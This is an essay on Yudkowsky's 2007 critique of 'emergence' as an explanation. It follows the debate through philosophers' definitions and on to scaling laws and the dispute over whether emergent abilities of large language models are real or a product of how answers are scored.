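# Yudkowsky's "The Futility of Emergence" and the use of "emergent" as an explanation in AI research

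## What Yudkowsky argued in 2007

Scientists and philosophers use "emergence" to mean behaviour that a whole system shows and its separate parts do not. For example, an ant colony finds food and builds a nest although no single ant knows what the colony needs. In AI research, the word has become common for abilities that appear in large neural networks without anyone having programmed them. Hardly anybody doubts that such behaviour exists, but people disagree about how much they learn from being told that it is "emergent".

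Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in August 2007 that people who are told a behaviour is "emergent" have learned next to nothing unless the speaker also describes how the parts produce it. In three blog posts, he described a general type of bad explanation (*Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, 25 August), argued that "emergence" was one (*The Futility of Emergence*, 26 August), and criticised the use of a related word (*Say Not "Complexity"*, 29 August).

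All three appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality. According to *history of less wrong*, it began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main contributors, and Yudkowsky's posts became the seed material for a new community blog, LessWrong, in February 2009. Readers called the daily posts the Sequences, and the later edited volume was titled *Rationality: A-Z*, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. In 2011, LessWrong members reran the posts for discussion with the original dates at the top, as in *[SEQ RERUN] Say Not "Complexity"* (MinibearRex, 2011).

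### Vitalism and the four signs

Yudkowsky's main example of a bad explanation was vitalism, the old theory that living matter moves and grows because it contains a special force, the élan vital, that dead matter lacks. He asked readers to picture someone who has dissected a hand but knows nothing of cells or biochemistry. This person can see the muscles, sees that the hand moves when its owner wants it to, and explains the movement by élan vital. The answer feels like knowledge, but it doesn't let them predict whether a moving hand will give off heat or absorb it, and they could give the same explanation after either result.

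According to a summary in the 2011 rerun of *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, the problem is that the theory "fails to constrain anticipation". A theory constrains anticipation when it makes some outcomes more expected than others, so that what people then observe can count for or against it.

Yudkowsky took his vitalist quotations from Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist, who wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky thought Kelvin was getting an emotional kick out of not knowing something. One commenter objected that "hitherto entered on" limits the claim to the science of Kelvin's day, and someone replied by pointing to the word "infinitely". The commenter has a point about that sentence, but Kelvin also wrote that the powers of living things were "infinitely different" from anything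 atoms could do by chance, which sounds much more like a claim about future physics too.

The same fault is easier to see in a joke Yudkowsky borrowed from Molière. A physician in one of the comedies explains that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive potency", which only means the power to put people to sleep.

Behind both examples is a claim about where mystery is. If something puzzles me, Yudkowsky argued, that is a fact about the state of my knowledge and tells nobody anything about the thing itself. In his words, "There are no phenomena which are mysterious of themselves." A question can be mysterious to somebody, then, but a good answer should take the mystery away. He called theories like vitalism mysterious answers to mysterious questions. A mysterious answer leaves the phenomenon as puzzling as it was while making people feel that they have an explanation. He gave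 four signs of one:

1. The answer stops people's curiosity and does not control what they expect to observe.
2. It has no moving parts. Its defenders point to a single blank substance or force and can't say why it behaves as it does.
3. The people who offer it cherish their ignorance, and speak proudly of how the phenomenon defeats ordinary science.
4. Once they have given the answer, the phenomenon is still just as wonderful and inexplicable.

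Most scientists would call the "moving parts" a mechanism, meaning a specific account of the parts and their interactions that lets someone derive or predict the behaviour.

### The charge against "emergence"

*The Futility of Emergence* criticised an idea still in use, which was riskier than attacking vitalism, a theory long abandoned. Yudkowsky argued that the usual definition of emergence, high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements, fits everything in the universe larger than a quark. He asked readers to imagine pointing at a market crash and saying "It's not a quark!" Nobody would take that for an explanation, and on the usual definition, "It's an emergent phenomenon!" explains no more. Critics have since offered narrower definitions.

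Yudkowsky was bothered most by the sentence "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!", which he had heard more times than he could count. He checked it against his list. He argued that accepting it ends people's curiosity without helping them make new predictions about how minds behave. It also gives them no internal model to take apart or adjust. By his account, the people who say it admit that they don't know the internals and are proud of this, contrasting the science of emergence with more mundane sciences. Intelligence remains as impenetrable to them as before.

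The lack of predictions and the lack of a mechanism are faults in the claim itself. The complaint about pride is weaker, because people who make a claim proudly can still be right. Yudkowsky also named nobody who talks this way, so the post is poor evidence of how common the habit was in 2007.

Yudkowsky objected to the noun "emergence" when people use it as an explanation in its own right. He accepted "X emerges from Y" where Y is a specific, detailed model that others can judge on its merits. "Arises from" works the same way. According to general relativity, which physicists can use to make calculations, gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime. If someone said instead that gravity is an "arising phenomenon", or that "arisence" explains it, everyone would notice that something was missing.

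Yudkowsky had made most of this argument two years earlier in a long essay, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), where he used an ant colony to illustrate an acceptable use of "emergent". A researcher might have a working model of how the colony's behaviour emerges from the behaviour of the ants. Such a model has parts and makes predictions, and those who like the word "emergent" are free to apply it. He also gave a warning there that he left out of the 2007 post, telling readers not to accept his opinion of emergence as confidently as they accept the scientific rejection of phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from burning things.

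Both the essay and the post contain two exercises for testing a sentence. The simpler one is to delete "emergent" and see whether anything changes. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", and it's hard to say what was lost. The same happens when "emergent" is deleted from the claim that colony behaviour is the "emergent outcome" of many ants interacting. Yudkowsky preferred to say that researchers can predict some aspects of colony behaviour with models that include individual ants but no variables for the colony as a whole. That claim is informative because it could be false, since such a model might fail without a colony-level variable.

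The other exercise is to replace "emergent" with "magical", which Yudkowsky thought was the word people used before they had "emergent". "Life is an emergent phenomenon" becomes "Life is a magical phenomenon", and human intelligence is described as a magical product of neurons firing instead of an emergent one. He suggested that both versions of each sentence fit exactly the same set of outcomes.

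This is a bit unfair to most speakers, since "magical" suggests that the ordinary laws have stopped applying and "emergent" usually doesn't. But it has some basis. In *Is Emergence Magic?*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter quotes an interview with Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book called *Emergence*. When asked what emergence is, Johnson called it "something magical that happens in certain systems". He immediately went on to talk about simple agents following simple rules, so he had at least the beginnings of a mechanism.

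### Marcello and the Rubik's Cube

*Say Not "Complexity"* describes catching the same mistake as it happens. Yudkowsky recounts an early conversation with Marcello, a young man who had competed nationally in mathematics and computing olympiads and later worked with him for a year on AI theory. Yudkowsky asked him how an AI might discover on its own how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Programming in a solution is trivial, but the hard part is how the AI would work out the laws of the cube and invent the idea of an "operator" or "macro", a fixed sequence of turns that it can reuse as a single step.

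Marcello began to answer that the AI would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another. Yudkowsky told him not to say "complexity". He explained that a particular algorithm may add some complexity, but complexity for its own sake only makes things harder. He was thinking of people who had told him that the Internet would "wake up" once it became complex enough. Marcello insisted that some amount of complexity had to be enough.

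He was probably right that a cube-solving AI can't be very simple, and the later success of ever larger neural networks has led people to reconsider that hunch. But payroll software is also complex and can't solve a cube, so knowing that a program must be complex doesn't help anyone find one that works.

A reference to the 2005 essay, which Marcello had read, changed his mind. Yudkowsky told him that saying "complexity" "doesn't concentrate your probability mass". Marcello immediately saw that "emergence" had the same fault, and said he now had to think about how the thing might actually happen.

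Yudkowsky called the mistake a skip-over. A person reaches a step they don't understand, puts a word there as if it were a cause, and moves on without noticing, even though the word doesn't change what they expect. He thought this happens below the level of words and doesn't require a special character flaw. He also suspected that academia makes it worse, because a paper whose model includes "emergent phenomena" looks finished, whereas a journal may reject one with a box that reads "then a miracle occurs". He offered no evidence for this beyond his own impression.

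Yudkowsky made clear that he objected to how people use the word "complexity," which also has strict mathematical senses. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, a follow-up from November 2008, he distinguished the impressive-sounding word from one of these senses, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. Someone who uses the term in this sense has not skipped over anything, because it refers to a definite quantity.

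He and Marcello made it a rule in their own work to say "magic" whenever they came to something they didn't understand, which was often. They would say "X magically does Y" to remind themselves that the problem was still unsolved. This is consistent with the exercise from three days earlier, where "magical" was the embarrassing word. On his view "magic" and "emergence" both contain no information, but nobody in an AI project mistakes "magic" for an answer.

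### What it means to concentrate probability mass

The phrase that persuaded Marcello comes from probability theory. *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* opens with a fable about physics students who touch a metal plate next to a hot radiator. The teacher has turned the plate around before they come in, so the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. Some students attribute this to air currents, others to strange patterns of metals in the plate, and none of them writes that it seems impossible. Their explanations would fit a plate that was warm on the near side equally well. A student who knew the equation for the diffusion of heat could work out from a few temperatures that somebody had moved the plate, and roughly when.

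To make the difference measurable, Yudkowsky compared probability to a lump of clay that a theorist spreads over the possible outcomes. The total is fixed at 100%, so putting more on one outcome leaves less for the others. Concentrating probability mass means putting a lot of clay on a few outcomes. Each theory gets credit according to how much of its clay was on the outcome that occurred.

Suppose an ant colony is about to move to one of ten possible nest sites. One person says only that the colony's choice will be emergent. That gives no reason to prefer any site, so each gets a probability of 0.1. Another person has a model of how scouts recruit other ants, which gives one site a probability of 0.7 and each of the other nine about 0.033. If the ants choose the favoured site, the evidence supports the model by 0.7 to 0.1, or 7 to 1. If they choose another site, the evidence is 0.1 to 0.033,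 or 3 to 1, against the model. If three independent moves all match the model's predictions, the evidence supports it by 7 × 7 × 7, or 343 to 1.

The modeller takes a risk, because a bad model does worse than no model. This one has to be right on more than about 36% of the moves to come out ahead in the long run. The person who said "emergent" will always do exactly as well as someone who knows nothing about the ants.

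The uniform probability of 0.1 is a simplification. Anyone who calls a mind or a colony emergent also knows many other things about it, and so expects some outcomes more than others. Yudkowsky's complaint is that calling it emergent doesn't change those expectations.

Yudkowsky's own example compares three levels of precision in predicting the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts. A precise theory gives 90% probability to 51, a vague theory gives 90% to the fifties as a whole (9% to each number), and complete ignorance gives 1% to every number from 0 to 99. If the digits are 51, the precise theory beats the vague one by 10 to 1, and the vague one beats ignorance by 9 to 1. But if three visits to the shop give 52, 51 and 58, the vague theory does far better, because it gave that sequence a chance of about one in a thousand, while the precise theory gave it about one in a million.

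A vague theory can therefore be useful, and Yudkowsky used this point to warn readers against treating his signs as a checklist. Nineteenth-century evolutionists had no equations and didn't know about DNA. Kelvin and other physicists of the time had calculated that the Sun could not have burned for more than about 40 million years, far too short for natural selection. The evolutionists were right, and the calculation was wrong because the physicists didn't know about nuclear reactions. A theory also doesn't always need a deeper mechanism. Physicists treat the electromagnetic field as fundamental, but they have exact rules for what it does, so the theory constrains anticipation extremely well.

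Vitalism fit Yudkowsky's argument less well than he had intended. In a comment on *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, a reader called Roy pointed out that the post itself describes how Friedrich Wöhler dealt the theory a major blow by synthesizing urea, a component of urine, through ordinary chemistry. If evidence could count against vitalism, the theory must have ruled something out. "Heh. A fair point!" Yudkowsky replied, and he conceded that every mysterious answer does forbid one experience, the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation. Another commenter argued that if vitalists held that living matter has a property that dead matter can't have, they had made a prediction and got it wrong, which would make élan vital an ordinary false theory rather than an empty one. That seems correct for any vitalist who would have predicted that Wöhler's synthesis was impossible.

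Chemists could prove vitalists wrong, but most people who call intelligence emergent don't take even that risk. They could accept a complete account of how neurons produce intelligence and still call it emergent. Such an account would refute only those who mean, as some philosophers do, that none is possible even in principle.

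## Objections from traffic jams, superconductors and simulated ants

Many commenters on *The Futility of Emergence* in 2007 disagreed with it. Several said they had never met anyone who offered emergence as an explanation. They considered it an ordinary descriptive word and listed things it described. This exasperated Yudkowsky, who had been arguing that an idea's strength lies in what it rules out. He wrote, "Tell me what it isn't!", because a list of emergent things, however long, doesn't show that anything is excluded.

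Commenters and later critics proposed at least five answers, which rule out very different things. But a word can rule something out without explaining anything. Yudkowsky raised this point too, asking what people can infer once they know that something is emergent. He noted that anyone can define the set of left-handed, red-haired Canadian women, but that the set probably has no interesting properties beyond its definition.

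### A jam with no accident

A commenter called Jadagul compared two traffic jams on an interstate. One is caused by a ten-car pile-up a mile ahead that has closed five of the six lanes. The other is caused by rush hour, when there are too many cars on the road and nobody in particular is to blame. On this view only the rush-hour jam is emergent, because the other has a single identifiable cause. Other commenters gave similar examples: market prices, which come from many separate transactions rather than a planner, and bee colonies, which people once thought the queen controlled.

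Drivers learn something from hearing that a jam is emergent in this sense. They should stop expecting to see flashing lights, and should expect the delay to end when rush hour does, not when a tow truck arrives. That constrains anticipation, so it passes Yudkowsky's own test. But it doesn't explain why heavy traffic stops instead of slowing down. Drivers would need a model of how they brake and how the braking spreads backwards from car to car to understand that.

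How much people learn from "intelligence is emergent" also depends on what they already believed. It could be news to someone who thinks that a designer must have planned intelligence, or that a little inner self in the brain does the thinking, and some commenters defended the sentence on those grounds. But most people trying to build an AI believe neither, and it's hard to see what the sentence would change for them.

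### Superconductors and the problem of choosing the parts

Another commenter thought superconductivity and ferromagnetism were perfect examples. Some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, and iron can become a magnet because its atoms line up. Yudkowsky replied that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too, and that this was the problem. He was right on the definition he had quoted, since the resistance of an ordinary copper wire also comes from many small things interacting.

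The commenter then said more exactly that these are phase transitions, which happen only when a large number of components interact. Liquid water can undergo one, but a hydrogen atom or a single water molecule can't. Rizi (2026), in *What is emergence, after all?*, uses a fridge magnet to illustrate such a transition. Below about 450 °C the tiny magnets inside it point the same way, and above that temperature heat scrambles them and the magnetism disappears. So a physicist who hears that a property is emergent in this sense should expect a threshold and look for it in large samples. The claim is informative because that expectation could turn out to be wrong for a given material.

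Calling a phenomenon emergent is still a long way from explaining it. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson pointed out that physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they explained it. Calling superconductivity emergent during those years would have been correct but wouldn't have helped them explain it.

A reader called Perplexed later objected to Yudkowsky's reply. Perplexed argued that nobody calls an ordinary wire's failure to superconduct emergent, because the wire's components don't superconduct either, so nothing new has appeared. This argument works if the components are atoms. But if they are the two halves of a superconducting wire, each half also superconducts, and by the same reasoning the wire's superconductivity isn't emergent. People therefore have to specify the parts before they can say whether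 a property is emergent.

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim made this point in 1948. They noted that the volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules. On their account, whether a property is emergent depends on a choice of parts, a list of facts about those parts, and a theory. The property is emergent if nobody can use the theory to deduce it from those facts, so it may stop being emergent under a better theory.

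Hempel and Oppenheim used the periodic table to argue against the philosopher C. D. Broad, who had thought it useless to look for a general law that would predict the properties of chemical compounds from those of their elements. In 1871 Mendeleev had used the table to predict an unknown element, germanium, and properties of several of its compounds. Chemists discovered the element in 1886. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that emergence reflects how much scientists know at a given time. This is very close to Yudkowsky's claim that mystery is a fact about the puzzled person, although his post doesn't mention them. They also thought that belief in permanent emergence encouraged scientists to give up.

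### Langton's ant

Sometimes people know all the rules and still can't predict what will happen. One commenter's example was Langton's ant, a simple program in which an "ant" walks around an infinite grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, and flips the colour of each square it visits. For a few hundred steps it draws simple, often symmetrical patterns. Then the pattern looks random. After roughly 10,000 steps the ant starts to build a "highway", repeating a cycle of 104 steps that shifts it diagonally each time. As far as anyone knows, it always ends up building this highway.

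The commenter called the highway emergent because he knew exactly how the ant worked but couldn't form even a simple model of how its rules led to a highway. Another reader suggested in 2009 that "emergent" really means "oh crap, this is too complicated for me".

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau defines weak emergence in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's abilities. He calls a property of a whole system weakly emergent if it follows from the complete facts about the parts but can be derived only by simulation, which means working through every step. The speed of the computer doesn't matter. If someone found a shortcut tomorrow, that would show the property had never been weakly emergent.

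Bedau answers Yudkowsky's challenge with three programs that run on a grid of living and dead cells. In All Life, every cell is alive from the second moment on. In Spreading Life, any dead cell next to a living one comes alive and stays alive. Anyone can predict what these two programs will do without running them, so neither has weakly emergent behaviour. The third is Conway's Game of Life, where a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, throws out debris in every direction. People ran it to find out whether it would grow forever, and it settled down after 1,103 steps.

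The same test gives different results for the two phases of Langton's ant. Once the ant is on its highway, its position a million steps later is easy to calculate by multiplying the shift from one 104-step cycle by 9,615 and following the last 40 steps. Only the route to the highway seems to need simulating.

In these cases the full mechanism, which is what Yudkowsky asked for, is available from the start. Calling the result weakly emergent adds that there's no quick way to derive it from the mechanism. That helps someone decide whether to look for a formula or run the program, but it doesn't help them guess that the ant will build a highway rather than a spiral. The claim is also hard to establish, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. Bedau himself treats weak emergence as a matter of degree.

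### Water, temperature and useful summaries

Another commenter noted that people can often ignore the parts. Water consists of molecules, but a simple mathematical model that treats it as perfectly smooth at every scale works very well. The commenter thought it remarkable, and extremely lucky for us, that such models exist.

Physicists call the general method coarse-graining, which means replacing many details with a few summary variables that still predict well, such as the pressure and density of a fluid. Rizi defines emergence as the case where many different detailed states correspond to one summary, and the summary remains predictive after most of the detail is gone. His simplest example is temperature, which is proportional to the average squared speed of the particles. Its relative random error is about 1/√N for N particles, which is about 10% with 100 particles and one part in a million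 with a trillion. For a single particle the error is as large as the temperature itself, so the variable is useless.

Anderson's article is the classic defence of this way of thinking. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but rejected the "constructionist" idea that scientists could start from those laws and work out the rest of the universe. In the ammonia molecule, a nitrogen atom sits on top of three hydrogens like the tip of a pyramid, and quantum mechanics lets it slip through to the other side about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and flips at a tenth of the rate. In phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, nobody had observed flipping at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules from living things, with about 40 atoms, never flip. The same laws apply to all four, but a chemist who studies sugar has to ignore flipping and treat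 left-handed and right-handed molecules as different.

This meaning excludes any system where leaving out the details ruins the predictions. In the Game of Life, changing one cell can change everything that follows. Bedau calls its behaviour emergent because there is no shortcut to predicting it, whereas Rizi's sense applies to water because such a shortcut exists. The two meanings are nearly opposite, but one system can satisfy both at different levels of detail. For example, Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few small stable shapes. Anyone can predict that much from experience, but they have to run the program to find out which shapes will be left.

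This proposal comes nearest of the five to an explanation, but only when somebody names the variables. A person who calls the brain emergent in Rizi's sense is hypothesizing that a few summary variables would predict what it does. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell apply much the same standard to language models. But finding the variables is most of the work of explaining a system, and Rizi admits there is no universal recipe for it.

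### A property the parts don't have

DragonGod (2017) gave the simplest answer, ten years after the post. *The Reality of Emergence* argues that a property is emergent if it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and none of the parts has it to any degree. By this definition, size and mass are not emergent, because elementary particles have them. Consciousness is emergent if no single neuron is even slightly conscious, so finding a slightly conscious neuron would refute the claim that consciousness is emergent.

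A commenter called gjm replied that having a mass may not be emergent, but having a mass greater than a kilogram is. A human brain weighs more than a kilogram and none of its neurons do, so on this definition its weight is as emergent as its ability to appreciate Mozart. Another commenter, magfrump, tried to fix this by calling a property emergent when it makes no sense to ask whether the parts have it. That excludes weight, since everything has some weight. But gjm pointed out that it makes sense to ask whether a neuron is conscious (the answer is presumably no), so consciousness would no longer be emergent. Size might become emergent, because it isn't clear what the size of an electron is. magfrump then withdrew most of the proposal.

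The philosopher David Chalmers had already rejected this definition in a 1990 newsgroup post, *Thoughts on emergence*, because file cabinets and decks of cards have many properties that their parts lack. He later attached the post to *Varieties of Emergence* (2002). In it, he also rejected defining emergence as something "inexplicable" and "magical", 17 years before Yudkowsky suggested replacing "emergent" with "magical".

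The broad definition has one good use, which is answering people who argue that a whole can't do something because its parts can't. A commenter imagined a programmer telling a philosopher about a plan to use logic gates to build an AI that understands Chinese. The philosopher says this is impossible, since logic gates don't understand Chinese even a little. "It will be an emergent property of the whole system" is a fair reply. The programmer in the story then offers to explain the code.

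### Does it matter that the definitions differ?

Yudkowsky found the variety of answers suspicious. In 2009 the programmer Eric Raymond defended the word "emergent" against his criticism. Raymond said that calling intelligence emergent means it cannot be explained in terms of neurons and groups of neurons alone. Yudkowsky replied that many people had told him emergence had a useful meaning, but each had given a different one. He compared such discussions to one between two theologians who can both say "God" without ever explaining what they mean.

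Raymond's definition differs from DragonGod's, although DragonGod insisted they were the same. A colony of army ants can form a living bridge from its members' bodies and a single ant can't, so this ability is emergent by DragonGod's definition. But if a model that includes only individual ants can predict how the colony forms the bridge, as Yudkowsky said of some colony behaviour, then the ability isn't emergent by Raymond's. Two people could therefore agree to call the colony emergent and still disagree about whether that model will work.

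But people also disagree about how to define "intelligence" and "cause", and nobody proposes to give those words up. When a reader raised this about "intelligence", Yudkowsky called it an interesting point and said he tried to say "optimization" instead where he could. The philosopher John Heil gives a better answer in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science* (2025). He argues that philosophers who disagree about causation can at least point to the same uncontroversial examples of it, while rival accounts of emergence seem to describe entirely different phenomena.

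That's a bit too strong, since nearly everyone would accept ant colonies and the Game of Life as examples of emergence. But the definitions above differ on which feature makes them emergent and what else counts. This is a good reason to ask people what they mean by "emergent", though it doesn't show that they mean nothing.

### Weak and strong emergence

Distinguishing strong from weak emergence would have prevented a lot of the argument. Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. His definition of weak emergence is looser than Bedau's, but both allow weakly emergent behaviour to follow entirely from the parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, weak emergence, unlike strong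 emergence, is compatible with physicalism, the view that basic physical facts make up and determine everything in nature.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist could know every physical fact about the brain and still be unable to deduce what it's like to see red. Bedau replies that strong emergence plays no part in current science, and that nearly all attempts to find scientific evidence for it rely on one theory of consciousness from the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports a lack of clear evidence, but says strong emergence wouldn't contradict the basic equations of physics, which leave open what forces there are.

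Yudkowsky's post conflates weak and strong emergence. The definition he quoted, behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements, describes weak emergence. But the faults he listed, such as the missing mechanism and the mystery that never goes away, fit strong emergence much better. Samuel Alexander would have been an ideal target, since he wrote in 1920 that investigators must accept the emergence of life with "natural piety" and that it "admits no explanation". The encyclopedia suggests that Alexander's theory may have been closer to weak emergence. If so, people can take this attitude without believing in strong emergence.

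Yudkowsky's posts undermine strong emergence as an explanation, because someone who says that consciousness can't be deduced from physics hasn't explained how it arises. Chalmers wouldn't disagree, since he thinks the explanation would have to come from new laws connecting physical states to experience, if scientists could find them. Yudkowsky offers little argument about whether strong emergence exists, beyond the bad record of vitalism. Weak emergence still works as a description. Calling something weakly emergent implies that an explanation in terms of its parts exists, and Yudkowsky objects to people who then act as if they had that explanation.

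### Was anyone making this mistake?

One commenter told Yudkowsky that he was attacking an imaginary opponent, and another pointed out that he had cited nobody. In 2025, a LessWrong user raised the objection again in *Emergence Spirals*, arguing that equating emergence with magic was a straw man. In response, a reader searched Google for "the power of emergence". The first page of results included the interview in which Steven Johnson called emergence "something magical" and an academic text that the reader considered respectable enough to count as an example.

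Someone else called this a "weakman", a real but poor version of the opposing view, because anyone who searches for a phrase like that will find bad writing, whereas Yudkowsky's example of a vitalist had been Lord Kelvin, a leading scientist of his day. The objection seems right about the search, which shows that such people exist but not how common they are. Heil's article is somewhat better evidence that the habit has spread to serious researchers. He gives examples from current scientific work, including claims that particles emerged from the radiation of the Big Bang, and argues that the word hides ignorance. But most of the scientists and philosophers above use "emergent" to describe something and then explain it.

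*Emergence Spirals* also proposed another definition, in which a stable system absorbs some disturbance and becomes the base for something new. This definition excludes the heat and noise of traffic, for example. The reader who had done the search objected that giving a different idea the same name does not answer the original criticism. The post's author replied that people should refine a vague concept before discarding it. Both have a point. No new definition turns "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!" into an explanation of intelligence, but Yudkowsky called emergence futile after showing only that one way of using the concept was futile.

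Some readers thought the post had become a way to avoid thinking. One complained that people link to it whenever an opponent says "emergent", and said this was hard to tell apart from an "applause light", Yudkowsky's term for a phrase used to win approval. You can't tell from such a link whether the opponent meant a traffic jam that forms without an accident, a program whose result can only be found by running it, or something magical. In the same discussion, another reader guessed that Yudkowsky had encountered a real mistake but hadn't realised that it was mostly confined to people trying to build artificial general intelligence.

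## Abilities that appear suddenly in larger language models

Marcello's hunch that some amount of complexity had to be enough seems more plausible today than it did in 2007. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Around 2020, developers found they could make these models far more capable by giving them more text and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Nobody had worked out beforehand how a network would do arithmetic or answer legal questions.

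Yudkowsky had argued against this kind of plan in his December 2008 post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. According to the summary quoted in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, people who want to make progress have to truly understand what they are trying to make. A commenter disagreed, writing "You can build things you don't understand," and noted that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand and that outperform other methods. The commenter turned out to be right, and natural selection had already set a precedent by producing human brains without understanding anything.

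Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong writer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, made the same objection in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). "EY hates the word emergence," he wrote, "but intelligence is an emergent phenomena." He argued that intelligence needs a fairly simple learning method and an enormous amount of computation, and that OpenAI had confirmed this by scaling up its GPT models.

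The success of scaling counts against Yudkowsky's view of how people would have to build AI, but it gives little support to "emergence" as an explanation. Cannell's predictions would be the same without the word "emergent", because they come from the claim that more computation in training gives more intelligence. People can also follow a recipe that works without being able to explain why it works, as bakers did for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

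### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers have a more exact version of the claim about computation, which they call a scaling law. It is a curve fitted to the results of many training runs, and it relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next, so it is a close relative of Yudkowsky's way of scoring theories. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which with simpler letters is:

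L = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from training runs. E is the error that remains however large the model gets. If a is 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the error from the second term. Training computation is proportional to p times d, so developers can use the formula to decide how to split a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text.

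A scaling law constrains anticipation because it predicts a larger model's loss, and the actual loss could land far from the curve. Researchers have also got these laws wrong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant several well-known models had trained on too little text. Lourie and colleagues found that small models follow a clear law only if researchers tune the training settings very thoroughly. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but got an accurate one with 256.

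The formula for a scaling law doesn't refer to grammar, arithmetic or any other computation inside the network, so it provides no mechanism. Yudkowsky accepted some theories without a deeper mechanism, such as electromagnetism, but a scaling law is much less informative because it gives only an average error over all kinds of text. A developer can know almost exactly what a model's loss will be without knowing whether the model will be able to add.

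### The 2022 definition

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Researchers cited the paper more than 5,500 times in four years, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across several sciences.

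A well-known example is adding three-digit numbers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got about 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Extending a straight line through the first two results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would have given a prediction far below the third. But the last step in size was also by far the largest, to about 13 times as many parameters, and with no models in between, these figures can't show how sudden the improvement was.

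Calling an ability emergent under this definition means that an extrapolation failed to predict it, but doesn't explain why the ability appeared. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that there were "few compelling explanations" for why the abilities appeared as they did. Their most concrete suggestion was that a problem requiring a certain number of sequential steps might need a network with at least about that many layers. This is a mechanism that a researcher could test by adding and removing layers.

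Without an explanation of why abilities appear, researchers guessed wrong about what a model lacked. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's architecture or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without the major changes they had proposed. But size can't be the whole cause, because a smaller PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, was still near chance. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be part of the reason.

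Calling an ability emergent in this sense is informative because it implies that a small model's failure is weak evidence about what a large one will do. Anyone who had put nearly all their probability on continued failure should spread it across other outcomes. This also matters for safety, since Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities. But the word doesn't help anyone predict which ability will appear next, or at what model size.

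### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way researchers scored answers had created many of the jumps. For example, a model might get credit for a five-token answer to a sum only if all five tokens are right. If each token independently has the same probability of being right, the probability of a correct answer is that probability raised to the fifth power.

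| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

A model family whose per-token accuracy improves steadily with size can therefore seem to acquire addition suddenly. Small tests strengthen this impression. If each token is right 30% of the time, the model gets about one sum in 400 right, and a test with 100 sums has a 78% chance of finding no correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the independence assumption is false and used the formula only as an approximation. For instance, a model that fails to carry may get several digits wrong at once.

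"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers were scored by the number of edits needed to correct them, instead of by exact match, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact matches. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as predicted if every token must be correct.

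Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had listed there appeared under just two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model ranked the correct option highest, and nothing otherwise. This count would be more persuasive if it came with a figure for how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules overall. The results for one model family, LaMDA, are better evidence, because its jumps disappeared on the same tasks when they scored the probability it gave to the correct option.

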